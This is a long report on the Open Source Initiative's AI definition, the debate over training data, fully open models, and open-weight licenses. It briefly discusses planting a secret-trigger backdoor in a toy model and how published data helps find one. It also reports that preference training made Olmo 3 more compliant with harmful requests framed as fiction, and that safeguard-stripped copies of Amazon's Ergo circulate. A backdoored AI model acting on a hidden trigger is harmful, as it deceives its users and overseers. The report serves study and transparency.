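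Microsoft offers the weights of Phi-2, a small language model, under the MIT license, but Phi-2 didn't meet the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) because it lacked required components, according to the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) final report on the drafting process. Microsoft has described the training data in general terms but hasn't published the dataset or a full recipe for rebuilding it, and a permissive license can't make up for that. This gap is common. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out that half of the ten most-used open models have an OSI-approved license, but that this doesn't mean they meet the OSAID.

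OSI thinks BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, would probably pass if BigScience changed the license, which restricts what people may use the model for. Even sensible restrictions would disqualify it, because the definition requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose. A new license wouldn't be enough for Meta's Llama 2, because Meta hasn't provided the required data information either. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reports that Meta rejected the definition as soon as it came out.

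OSI calls these results "a learning moment" and not certifications. The volunteers used drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, and most couldn't finish their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documentation. The developer LLM360 assessed its own models. OSI first said that Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, would fail under any license because its developers hadn't shared data information, but later said that a change of license would probably be enough for it to pass.

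OSI doesn't plan to certify AI systems. It will review legal terms, as it does for software, and leave others to judge whether a particular system complies. This works fairly well for software, because anyone can read the license and see whether the source code is there. With an AI system, somebody has to decide whether a long description of the data would let a skilled person rebuild the system. *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, from the think tank Open Future, supports the definition but argues that someone must check individual systems as well as licenses. *Open Source to require documentation for the first time for AI*, a post on OSI's forum, calls the draft "unimplementable" and "unenforceable", partly because volunteers couldn't review every system.

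OSI has set up a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face where people can submit systems and work together to evaluate them, according to nickvidal's *How to contribute*. Without an official reviewer, though, the public will often have to rely solely on the developer's claim that a system complies.

### How OSI wrote the definition

OSI started discussing AI with outside experts in 2022. It considered a slow public process that would have ended in 2025, similar to the one that produced version 3 of the GPL. Its partners worried that by then "open source AI" would have lost any clear meaning, or that EU regulators would have written their own definition. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required support from the people who develop, deploy and use AI and from those whom AI decisions affect, such as loan applicants, and it wanted examples of existing systems that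 met the definition.

OSI hired a consultancy, Do Big Good, to run what it called a co-design process. More than 50 volunteers took part, of whom OSI estimates that 31% developed open-source AI and 90% used it. At workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa, participants adapted the four freedoms. In early 2024, 32 people in four groups then studied one system each: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia (a language model from the nonprofit EleutherAI) and OpenCV (a library for analyzing images). They voted on which components someone would need in order to use, study, modify and share a system. OSI sorted the results into four levels:

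- **Required:** code for training, testing and running the model, its architecture, its parameters, and supporting libraries.
- **Likely required:** code for preparing the data.
- **Maybe required:** training datasets, testing datasets, usage documentation and the research paper.
- **Likely not required:** evaluation code, benchmark data and several kinds of documentation.

OSI put the cutoff just above "maybe required", which left out the training data. It later called this line arbitrary and said it was testing whether a definition without the data could include Pythia, which was trained on the legally disputed Pile dataset, and still exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. Checking a definition against familiar cases is sensible, but it also means OSI had some idea of which models should qualify before the volunteers began their reviews.

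The vote was flawed because only members of the Llama 2 group could vote −1 on a component. OSI did not learn of this until September 2024, when someone pointed it out on the forum. It removed the negative votes, recounted and got the same results.

A bigger weakness is that OSI relies on the vote to explain why the definition doesn't require training data, but also insists that the vote only signaled priorities. The voters were 32 volunteers. Some had answered public calls, and Do Big Good recruited the others, often to include people from underrepresented groups and regions. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, and three of the six in the Pythia group worked for EleutherAI. Their knowledge of the systems was useful, but such a small group can't show what AI developers in general need.

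On October 10 and 11, OSI brought 18 experts to Paris to discuss training data, the most contentious issue. Their recommendations went into a separate white paper, and the definition didn't depend on it. The board approved the final text in Raleigh on October 27, and OSI announced it the next day at the All Things Open conference. Minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2024) list nine board members present at the meeting and two absent.

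### Complaints about the process and OSI's authority

Carlo Piana, chair of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) board, called the process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair" in OSI's release announcement (2024). Critics complained that it was undemocratic, that OSI had chosen the volunteers in a biased way and that the results showed no consensus. Some companies said they hadn't had time to get an official position approved internally. OSI lists these objections in its final report without answering them, but accepts elsewhere in the report that the pace sometimes hindered consensus.

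A forum post called *The Missing Third Leg* goes further and argues that OSI had settled the question of training data in advance and ignored dissent all year. Its author had GPT-4o search transcripts of OSI's public meetings for signs of bias and predetermined positions. A model asked to look for these signs is likely to find some, so the results are weak evidence of OSI's motives. They are better evidence that people kept objecting, which OSI doesn't deny.

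In *Open Source When We Say So*, the lawyer Mitchell objects to the phrase "OSI-approved" in the OSAID. The Open Source Definition never mentions OSI, so a program can be open source even if OSI never looks at its license. Under the OSAID, a developer could release all the data, code and weights under a new license that lets anyone do anything, and the system still wouldn't qualify until OSI approved the license. Mitchell thinks this gives OSI the "sole indispensable, gate-keeping role", perhaps by accident.

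Mitchell is right about the wording, and approval can take a while. ModelGo, a set of licenses for AI models, was still under discussion in January 2026, according to board minutes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI, 2026). Developers can avoid the wait by using a license OSI has already approved, but few of those mention weights. OSI could fix the problem by requiring terms that guarantee the four freedoms, whether or not OSI has approved those terms.

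Other critics question whether OSI should have written a separate definition at all. Bruce Perens would apply his original Open Source Definition to AI. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, the Software Freedom Conservancy's Kühn (2024) saw the definition's release as something software freedom advocates had feared for decades.

Mozilla, SUSE, the Eclipse Foundation and Bloomberg endorsed the definition at launch, though none of the largest AI companies did. In its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OpenForum Europe called the definition's spirit "clear and sensible" but thought parts of the text needed more work.

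### Two years later

OSI's final report promised that a committee would suggest changes to the text every quarter. In August 2025, OSI staff reviewed the definition's first ten months at two conferences in Amsterdam. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) welcomes the growth of open datasets and notes that the developers of DeepSeek R1 and IBM's Granite models were releasing more of their training code. It also criticizes the common use of "open source AI" to mean only open weights. OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, defended a single pass-or-fail threshold, while some other organizations prefer to measure degrees of openness. OSI promised to keep developing the definition. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), the notice for a conference session that October, mentioned recommendations to the board for an updated version.

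Maffulli left OSI in October 2025 to expand his work on open-source AI and data governance, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI charts next phase for the organization with executive director search* (2025). Deborah Bryant then ran OSI for six months until Duane O'Brien took over in April 2026. FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026) reports that some people blame Maffulli's departure on the 2025 board election, in which OSI disqualified several candidates who opposed the OSAID. OSI paused its 2026 election. It was also short of money because a new grant from the Sloan Foundation, which had helped pay for the co-design process, was late.

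The British industry group OpenUK concluded in its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) that the definition "did not gain support". That is too strong, given the list of endorsers, and OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, was already a critic of the definition. But OpenUK also observes that people have moved from talking about "open source" models to talking about "open weight" ones. OSI had wanted people to make that distinction, so the definition may have had some success even among companies that ignore its requirements.

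OSI is consulting people again about the definition's future. In October 2026 it held the first of its Open Source AI Salons, a series of small discussions, in Raleigh, and it scheduled another in Barcelona for the following week. According to OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), the salons follow the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. Attendance in Raleigh was by invitation. These private discussions may suit company employees, who had found it hard to comment in public during the original process. They will also make it harder for outsiders to see who influenced a new version, and critics already distrust how OSI wrote the first one.

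When the Open Source Initiative (OSI) posted *ATO 2026* (2026) on December 1, 2026, its website still listed only version 1.0 of the definition. OSI hasn't announced a date for a revision. A revision could make some useful changes without reopening the argument over unshareable data. For example, it could explain what "substantially equivalent" means and specify whether developers must share the open data they used or only list it.

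## Must the training data be open?

People can usually adapt a model without its training data, but they need the data to rebuild the model or check what went into it. OSI has good legal reasons for accepting a detailed description instead of the data, but its critics are right that a description doesn't let people do everything open source normally allows. Several groups now publish large models with their training data, though these models still perform worse than the best models released as weights only.

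### What the data makes possible

Training data matters most when someone wants to know why a model behaves badly. In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gave an example involving Olmo 3, the successor to its OLMo models. One training stage used pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. It made Olmo 3 more capable in general but also more willing to help with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Researchers at the company Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected one discouraged it. They could then test changes to those pairs.

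They also found that the same stage made Olmo 3 more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior nobody would have thought to test for. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own data, but the method clearly requires the individual pairs, not just a description of how Ai2 collected them.

Other researchers choose models for the same reason. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes language models, included OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus because their training data is known. It also relied on checkpoints from successive stages of training.

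Data can also help people look for planted content. A developer could create a backdoor by training a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), the Debian developer Mo Zhou described a plan to put one in a toy model using a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. Zhou wanted to see how people who consider weights the preferred form for modification would repair the model by changing its numbers. More training might remove the backdoor, but they would struggle to show that it was gone. Published data would let them search for the examples that created it. This only works if the developer trained on the published data, which Hatta's reproducible builds would let others check.

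A third use of the training data is removing a source. If a publisher proves that a model memorized its books, a developer who has the data can delete the books and retrain the model. Someone who has only the weights can train the model not to reproduce the books but can't be sure that the text is no longer stored in the weights.

Even developers who have all the training data rarely retrain a model from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes excluding web pages whose owners have opted out of AI training, including pages copied before the owner opted out. But Apertus 1.5 continues from the weights of Apertus 1.0, so a page whose owner opted out between the two versions may still influence the new model.

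### Are weights like a compiled program?

Many critics of OSI's definition compare weights to a compiled program, and the data and training code to its source. The security researcher Bruce Schneier calls the training data a neural network's source code in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. A participant in OSI's forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* argues that if every compiled copy of the database program PostgreSQL disappeared, anyone with the source code could compile it again, but if every copy of Llama's weights disappeared, nobody could rebuild them without Meta's data and code.

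The comparison holds for rebuilding, although training costs far more than compiling and rarely gives exactly the same result. It also helps explain some kinds of modification. A participant in another forum thread, *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, compares training on slightly less data to compiling the text editor Emacs without an optional feature. Having the training code but no data at all is like trying to compile Emacs from nothing.

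The comparison with compiled programs fails for fine-tuning, because people often change a model's weights by training it on new examples, and nobody adds a feature to a compiled program that way. The developers of Apertus 1.5 had the data, the code and a supercomputer, but they still chose to teach the existing models to understand images and audio, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one. For them, the old weights were part of the preferred form for modification.

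But they also needed suitable data. Their first attempt with the smaller model accidentally left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. The model got worse at text tasks and its test scores didn't recover, so they started over. They had also adjusted the weights too aggressively, so the missing data may not have been the only cause. Outsiders who fine-tune a model whose training data is secret face this risk without knowing what mixture the model originally learned from.

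A participant in *Training data access* rejects the comparison between training data and source code, because a model performs the same well-defined calculations whether or not anyone knows its training data. That is true, but a compiled program's instructions are also well defined, and people still want the source code because the instructions are hard to understand.

Accepting or rejecting the comparison between model weights and compiled code doesn't settle whether training data must be open. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) wants free training data, yet its director, Zoë Kooyman, said in her slides at the developer conference FOSDEM that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent of source code. By contrast, the French consultancy inno3 treats weights as compiled code in *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, but would accept a description of the data when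 the developer can't lawfully share it.

### What the free-software groups want

The FSF takes the strictest position. FOSS Force quotes the FSF as saying that a machine-learning application isn't free "unless all its training data" and the related scripts are free too. According to Kooyman's slides, users should also be able to retrain a model from scratch, not only train it further.

If developers have a moral reason to withhold training data, such as protecting medical records, the FSF would still call their application nonfree, but says that using it "could be ethically excusable". In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a forum participant defending OSI's definition describes this as very similar to OSI's position. Both bodies agree that training data isn't source code in the usual sense, and their dispute is about the label. OSI could call a model trained on private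 medical records open source, while the FSF would only say that people might be justified in using it.

The FSF has kept to this position. In March 2026 it said that Anthropic's training data apparently included a biography of Richard Stallman to which the FSF holds a copyright. It urged the company to share its complete training inputs and its model with users, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*.

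The Software Freedom Conservancy is less certain. Kühn thinks models should ideally be trained only on public data under free licenses, but he doesn't know whether that is the only way to respect users' rights. He finds the relationship between data and weights "much more complicated" than the one between source code and a compiled program, and expects finding the right boundary to take at least a decade. He therefore wanted OSI to publish recommendations instead of a definition. The Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* is openly aspirational, and its drafters deliberately avoided endorsing products just because people already used them.

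Two of OSI's best-known critics have other concerns. Bruce Perens told FOSS Force that he worries most about AI systems that remember conversations. He argues that their users become contributors, and that most would rather keep what they said private. This concern doesn't apply to a fixed file of weights, which doesn't learn from its users. Amanda Brock of OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" wherever possible. She would define openness separately for software, data, models and weights, since the law treats each differently.

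Debian came closest to adopting a binding rule. In April 2025 it began discussing a proposal by Zhou, which eight developers seconded. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have barred models released under a free license but without their training data or training program from "main", the section of Debian's archive reserved for free software. It left open whether the "non-free" section could include them. The rule could have excluded models that meet OSI's definition.

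Zhou withdrew the proposal on May 8, before a vote, because he thought the community was "underprepared". Supporters of other options had little time to write them, and nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. A supporter on Debian's mailing list said that the cost and difficulty of hosting the raw data were among the main objections. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew a rival proposal the same day to avoid forcing an early vote. Debian has therefore neither adopted nor rejected the rule.

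### OSI's case for accepting a description

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) gave four legal reasons in 2025 for not requiring developers to release the training data itself. Patients may let a hospital use their records to train a model without agreeing to have them published. Copyright differs between countries, so a dataset that is lawful to share in one may be unlawful to share in another. OSI's example is Italy, where the state claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*. The EU's data-mining exception doesn't cover redistribution. Finally, any huge dataset will contain some protected material by accident, and OSI thinks a model shouldn't lose its open-source status when somebody finds it.

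The point about patients is the hardest to answer. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* suggests asking patients for consent to share their data, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. The paper also cites AlphaFold's database of 200 million predicted protein structures as proof that valuable open data keeps appearing, but protein structures aren't private records.

The data-mining argument is also serious. A European university might lawfully train a model on millions of web pages that it couldn't lawfully republish. A participant in *Training data access* points out that if the university had to publish the data, it would lose much of the benefit of the data-mining exception, which suits open developers well.

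These reasons show that many developers can't publish their data, but not that users can manage without it. In ordinary software, a company may have licensed a proprietary library whose source it isn't allowed to release. Nobody would call the whole program open source, even if the company documented the library well and withheld the source only to obey its contract. The two sides disagree about whether the label should describe what users receive or what a developer could reasonably be expected to release.

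OSI requires developers to describe their training data but not to release it, partly because it feared that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a niche. So far, few popular models have met even this weaker rule. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August and found that none included the data recipe that OSI asks for. Laws against sharing data don't explain this, because OSI asks only for a description.

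### The compromises on OSI's forum

By late 2024, many critics no longer demanded that all training data carry an open license and would accept data that anyone could obtain. One example is Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages that Amazon hosts for free. The opening post of *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* mocks the idea that this archive is too legally risky for open-source AI but safe enough for Amazon to host.

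The post backs a proposal by Karsten Wade that used OSI's four classes of data. The proposal would let developers train on open and public data, but not on obtainable or unshareable data. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, made a similar objection to the last two classes in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*.

Wade's rule answers some of OSI's concerns, because a developer could point to an archive hosted by somebody else instead of redistributing the data. The hospital's model would still fail, as would one trained on a paid archive of medical journals. A developer also couldn't guarantee that public data would stay public, so a model might lose its open-source status if the archive removed some pages. OSI could avoid this by applying the test only on the day of release, but people might later be unable to rebuild the model.

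*Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, posted by a participant called arandal, proposes that developers could use proprietary data only if they gave everyone the right and "the means to modify the system to use only" openly licensed data. Developers could also require anyone who modified the model to use open data, as a kind of copyleft. The proposal would accept the hospital's model if an open substitute for the patient records existed. One reply objected that users still couldn't study the system as it was, and would be free to do little more than fine-tune it. The proposal also didn't say how well the substitute had to work. If the hospital's model missed half the tumors after being retrained on open data, the right to retrain it would be of little use.

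A simpler compromise would require developers to publish whatever data they lawfully can and describe the rest. OSI's 2025 report presents the definition as if it already worked this way, listing the complete training data among the requirements and allowing detailed information "when distribution isn't possible". The definition actually requires only the description. Changing it to match the report would exempt the hospital from publishing its data, but not a company that kept its data secret purely for commercial advantage. But a company could claim that sharing almost anything it had copied from the web was legally risky, and OSI doesn't review individual systems.

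### Who needs which parts

The lawyer Luis Villa thinks the traditional four freedoms focus too much on developers. In *freedoms-for-who, revisited briefly*, he suggests that developers mainly want to modify things, scientists to replicate them, and governments to understand what they regulate. Businesses mostly want cheap reuse and rarely modify open-source software. Villa concludes that replication and transparency require attention to data, while weights are enough for most developers and many businesses.

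Separating the purposes shows where a description can stand in for the data:

| Purpose | Example | Parts needed | Is a description of the data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | A library fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its catalogue | Weights, inference code and some training code | Usually |
| Study | Researchers ask how a model stores a fact, or where it learned it | Weights for the first question; data and checkpoints for the second | Only for the first question |
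| Rebuilding | A university repeats the training without one source | Data, data-processing code, training code and a lot of computing | Only for building a similar model |
| Accountability | A regulator checks a hiring model for biased training examples | The model, the data and records of how the developer used it | Not if the regulator has to verify it |

Accountability is the one purpose that needs the data but may not need it to be public. A regulator could inspect the hospital's records in confidence and publish its conclusions, much as an auditor inspects a company's accounts. This would address many worries about bias without making patients' records public, but it wouldn't help an independent scientist who wanted to repeat the training or a user who distrusted the regulator.

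### Models that publish their data

Developers of "fully open" models release the training data and code along with the weights. The data is usually downloadable, but some authors may not have agreed to its use. EleutherAI's Common Pile is limited to text that is openly licensed or in the public domain, while most larger training sets also contain web pages whose authors never chose a license.

The table lists some recent fully open models. "Active" parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token, which in some designs are only a small part of the network.

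| Model | Size | Training text and other data | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | 7 and 32 billion parameters | 5.9 trillion tokens in the main mixture | The 32-billion model was within a few points of strong rivals on mathematics and code |
| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens for version 1.0, then 2–4 trillion more | The smaller model followed instructions better than every model tested against it |
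| Marin Snowball (October 2026) | 67 billion, 2 billion active | 10 trillion tokens | 9 to 15 months behind models of similar size |
| Marin 535B (pretraining finished November 2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion tokens | Too early to compare |

*Olmo 3* (2025), the source of the Olmo 3 results, also reports that the 32-billion-parameter version beat the version of the much larger Apertus 70B available at the time. Particle News reports that the full data collection, Dolma 3, contains 9.3 trillion tokens. Ai2 said Olmo 3's reasoning version was competitive with models such as Qwen 3 after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

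Apertus comes from Swiss public universities and a national supercomputing center. *Apertus* (2025) describes excluding data without a permissive license and using a training method that discourages the model from memorizing text verbatim. Xu and colleagues also excluded material with noncommercial or share-alike licenses. These precautions didn't always remove much data. For one large collection of web pages and images, excluding sites that had opted out removed only about 2% of the material. Keeping only sites in the team's database of opt-out records would have removed 96%. Whether developers assume permission or check for it therefore matters far more than whether they honor actual objections.

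Apertus's weights are licensed under Apache 2.0, but people must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading them. Depending on what the policy forbids, Apertus could fail OSI's definition for the same reason as BLOOM.

### Is full openness possible at the frontier?

The Marin project, which began at Stanford, is the best test so far of whether people can train a very large model openly. Its developers publish their code, data choices and failed experiments while they work. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes assembling 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens and removing 2.13 trillion as duplicates. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the 535-billion-parameter model finished its main training on November 5. So there is enough downloadable text to train a very large open model, and developers can do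 the work in public.

Marin's developers haven't published what the run cost. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026) (roughly, "Stanford Launches the Marin Project") that the run would use 11 Nvidia systems for about three months. Each system has 72 processors, so the run would take around 1.7 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour, the computing would cost about $7 million, not counting staff, experiments or later training. That is little for the largest AI companies but far too much for most universities. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Marin relied on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife.

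The training run used about 2.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of the amount above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The run was therefore large, but much smaller than the biggest commercial ones.

Money limits the other projects too. The Apertus team trained its larger model on half the data it had planned, to save resources for its next project. Microsoft has hired Ai2's former chief executive and Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads OLMo, and The Decoder links the departures partly to a change in Ai2's funding. Ai2 is still releasing fully open models, but the newest, described in *Introducing Olmicro*, have at most 2.7 billion parameters.

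Public data for the later stages of training is also scarce. Feuer (2026) says in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little high-quality data is public for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets graded on them. Other new AI companies buy private datasets from brokers, which Marin won't do. This may partly explain why Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind open-weight models of its size. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are themselves about four months behind the best closed models. Snowball is probably further behind the best closed models than the sum of these two lags, because it is much smaller than the leading models.

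Developers of fully open models also depend on the companies they hope to offer an alternative to. Most of Marin's raw text came from a few labs that publish datasets, and Apertus uses several Nvidia datasets. If those companies stopped publishing, the existing copies would remain but gradually go out of date.

A fully open model at the frontier therefore looks technically possible but unlikely without much more public or charitable money. A rule that required open training data would currently exclude the most capable downloadable models. Some models would still qualify, though OSI once feared that none would, and they are already good enough for a lot of research and ordinary use.

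## What do open-weight licenses allow, and can the labels be trusted?

Most open-weight licenses let a company run a model, adapt it and build products on it. Several of the newest exclude companies that sell access to models, and some also exclude large companies or forbid particular uses. The license tag on a download page is a poor guide to these terms. About two-thirds of the models on Hugging Face have no recognizable tag, and the tags on many others omit conditions attached to an earlier model or dataset.

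### Apache, modified MIT and limits on hosting

The French company Mistral used three different licenses within eleven months, so its models are useful for comparing them. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has the Apache 2.0 license. A company of any size may use, change, sell or host the model for customers, as long as copies keep the license and notices. A researcher may publish a modified version, and a rival lab may train it further and sell the result under another name. rgb.ir's *Mistral Large 3* notes that Apache 2.0 doesn't limit the number of users or set rules about naming. The MIT license gives much the same freedom.

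Mistral released Devstral 2, a coding model, the same month under what it calls a modified MIT license. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) repeats most of the MIT text, then denies all rights to anyone whose company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the previous month. Such a company can't use the model internally without buying a license, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model including open source*. The cap could also affect researchers, because a large university takes in more than $20 million a month and the license doesn't specify whether a university counts as a "company".

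Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 under a different adaptation of the MIT license, which drops the revenue cap. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a German guide to the release, explains that a company needs a separate license for any commercial use if it or an affiliate runs a "model as a service" business, which means giving outsiders access to the model over the internet with substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data. A company may still build the model into particular features of its own software, such as a button that summarizes contracts. The license doesn't define how much control is too much, so it is unclear how it treats products like a general chat window, where customers can type anything.

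Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a coding model, on December 1, 2026. Its license also restricts hosting, but only for companies with revenue of $20 million or more over twelve months. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), that figure covers the whole corporate group, regardless of how much the company earns from Ergo. Anyone may fine-tune, share or sell Ergo if they include the license and follow Amazon's use policy. The license has no rule about training a rival model on Ergo's output, but it prohibits using Ergo to reconstruct the data Amazon trained it on.

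Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 is similar. Its hosting restriction appears to start at $20 million in group revenue, and very large products have to display the model's name. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the newest version, lists a separate license named after that model, so a company that has checked K3's terms still needs to check the new ones.

These differences in wording determine who can use a model. Suppose a bank with revenue of $50 million a month wants a coding assistant for its own programmers, and a start-up with revenue of $5 million a year wants to sell access to open models. The Devstral 2 license excludes the bank but allows the start-up, and the Large 4 license does the opposite. Ergo's license allows both until the start-up's revenue reaches $20 million a year. All three licenses violate the Open Source Definition's ban on discrimination.

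### Llama and responsible-use licenses

Meta's license for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and it restricts how other developers name the models they derive from Llama. The threshold exempts nearly every business except Meta's biggest rivals. Everyone else must still follow Meta's use policy, which prohibits uses such as weapons development. The policy also withholds the license for Llama 4's multimodal models from companies based in the EU, though Europeans may use products that other companies build with those models.

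Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), such as BLOOM's, restrict how people use a model more than who can use it. A typical one lets companies of any size use the model commercially but prohibits purposes such as surveillance or spreading misinformation. Anyone who fine-tunes the model must pass on the same prohibitions. This requirement resembles copyleft, except that the terms passed on restrict users' freedoms instead of preserving them.

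Amazon's policy for Ergo requires human oversight, testing and notices to users when the model contributes to decisions about credit, medicine, employment or legal matters. Amazon says it didn't design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The policy also prohibits deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. On a plain reading, a safety researcher who removes the model's refusals to study how they work would break this rule. KIberblick found that modified versions without the safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face a day after the release.

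| License | Company making its own product | Researcher | Rival lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT (Mistral Large 3) | Yes, at any size | Yes | May train it further, host it and sell it |
| Modified MIT (Devstral 2) | Only up to $20 million in monthly revenue | Yes, unless the employer exceeds the cap | Shut out above the cap, even for internal tests |
| Mistral's license for Large 4 | Yes, if customers don't get general access to the model | Yes | Needs a license for commercial use if it sells model access |
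| Kimi K3 | Yes; very large products must display the name | Yes | Needs an agreement to host it at $20 million in group revenue |
| Amazon Ergo | Yes, within the use policy | Yes, but may not bypass safeguards | May adapt and sell it; needs a contract to host it at $20 million in annual revenue |
| Llama 4 | Yes, below 700 million users, within the use policy and outside the EU | Within the same policy | Must follow Meta's naming rule; the largest need permission |
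| RAIL | Yes, except for prohibited purposes | Same exceptions | Must pass the prohibitions on |

The case for use restrictions is that they let developers publish a model without appearing to approve of every use of it, and withdraw permission from someone who abuses it. But developers usually can't see what people do with a downloaded model, and a license is unlikely to deter someone planning fraud.

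The legal basis is also uncertain. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the developer has to rely on contract, which works as badly here as it does for unowned code. Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley have argued that many AI companies' terms of use are legally fragile. Revenue caps are just as uncertain legally but probably work better in practice, because large companies' legal departments would rather pay for a license or choose another model than test the caps in court.

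### The argument over "open source"

Companies often use "open source" for any model whose weights people can download. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* listed Mistral Large 3 among "open-source models", and Microsoft called the model "fully open", although Mistral had published nothing about its training data.

People who call open-weight models "open source" have a reasonable argument. OSI itself approved the Apache license, which lets anyone run, change and resell a model released under it. The weights are also enough for most developers, and the label misleads few people if nearly everyone now understands it to mean downloadable weights.

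OSI and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reply that "open source" has a good reputation because open-source software let people see how a program was made, and that AI companies borrow this reputation without showing how their models were made. On the day Mistral Large 3 came out, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused Mistral of open-washing. He argued that the practice draws attention away from projects that release more, and that proper evaluation and compliance testing are impossible without documented data. "Impossible" is too strong for evaluation, since anyone with the weights can test the model on new questions. The complaint is fairer for published benchmarks, because outsiders can't check whether the model trained on the answers.

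I think the complaint about attention is right only if buyers would otherwise choose the more open project, and nobody in this dispute has measured whether they would.

The companies have since changed their wording. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* and Amazon (2026) describe the companies' latest models as "open-weight" or "open-weights". The change may have more to do with the new licenses than with OSI, since Mistral's Large 3 had an OSI-approved license and Large 4 doesn't.

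### One model under three standards

Some groups grade releases instead of passing or failing them as OSI does, so that a developer gets credit for each thing it publishes.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents called cards that describe the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I adds the datasets, the data-processing code and checkpoints. Every required item needs an open license.

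The European Open Source AI Index has no classes. Its assessors look at 14 aspects of a release, grouped under availability, documentation and access, and mark each one open, partly open or closed. Mistral Large 3 makes a useful test because its license is as permissive as they come:

| Standard | Form of the result | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | Pass or fail | Fails, because Mistral hasn't described the training data |
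| Model Openness Framework | Class I, II or III, or none | Probably none, because there is no data card |
| European Open Source AI Index | A mark for each aspect | Weights available; no information on the data for pretraining or fine-tuning |

The last row comes from the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, and the other two results follow from the same facts. The index also assesses whether OSI-approved licenses cover the whole project, including the data and training code. Releasing only the weights under Apache 2.0 doesn't meet that standard.

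A graded scheme is more informative here because Llama 2 and Mistral Large 3 both fail OSI's test, yet a company can do far more with Mistral's model. With a list of marks, a university that wants to repeat the training can also see from the first line that it can't.

Adding the marks up would lose that advantage. A developer could gain points for a paper, a model card and documentation while withholding the data, but none of those would help the university. The marks also don't reflect how much a license matters to a particular user. If Mistral had released the same Large 3 files under Large 4's terms, most of the 14 marks would stay the same, but a hosting company would have lost the right to sell the model. Pass-or-fail rules suit legal definitions and purchasing policies, which require a yes or no. The separate marks are more useful for choosing a model than a verdict or a total.

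Grades also depend on the quality of the assessors' research. An earlier version of the European Open Source AI Index entry for Mistral Large 3 dated the model to February 2025, ten months too early, and supported its comment on fine-tuning data with a link to a much older and smaller Mistral model. The newer version corrects both errors.

### Permissive labels without a license

All three standards assume that somebody has checked the license. Most users see only a license tag. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have published two audits of how reliable those tags are.

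The first paper, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined items tagged with the permissive licenses MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. The researchers use "permissive washing" for a permissive label that lacks the license text and copyright notice needed to support it.

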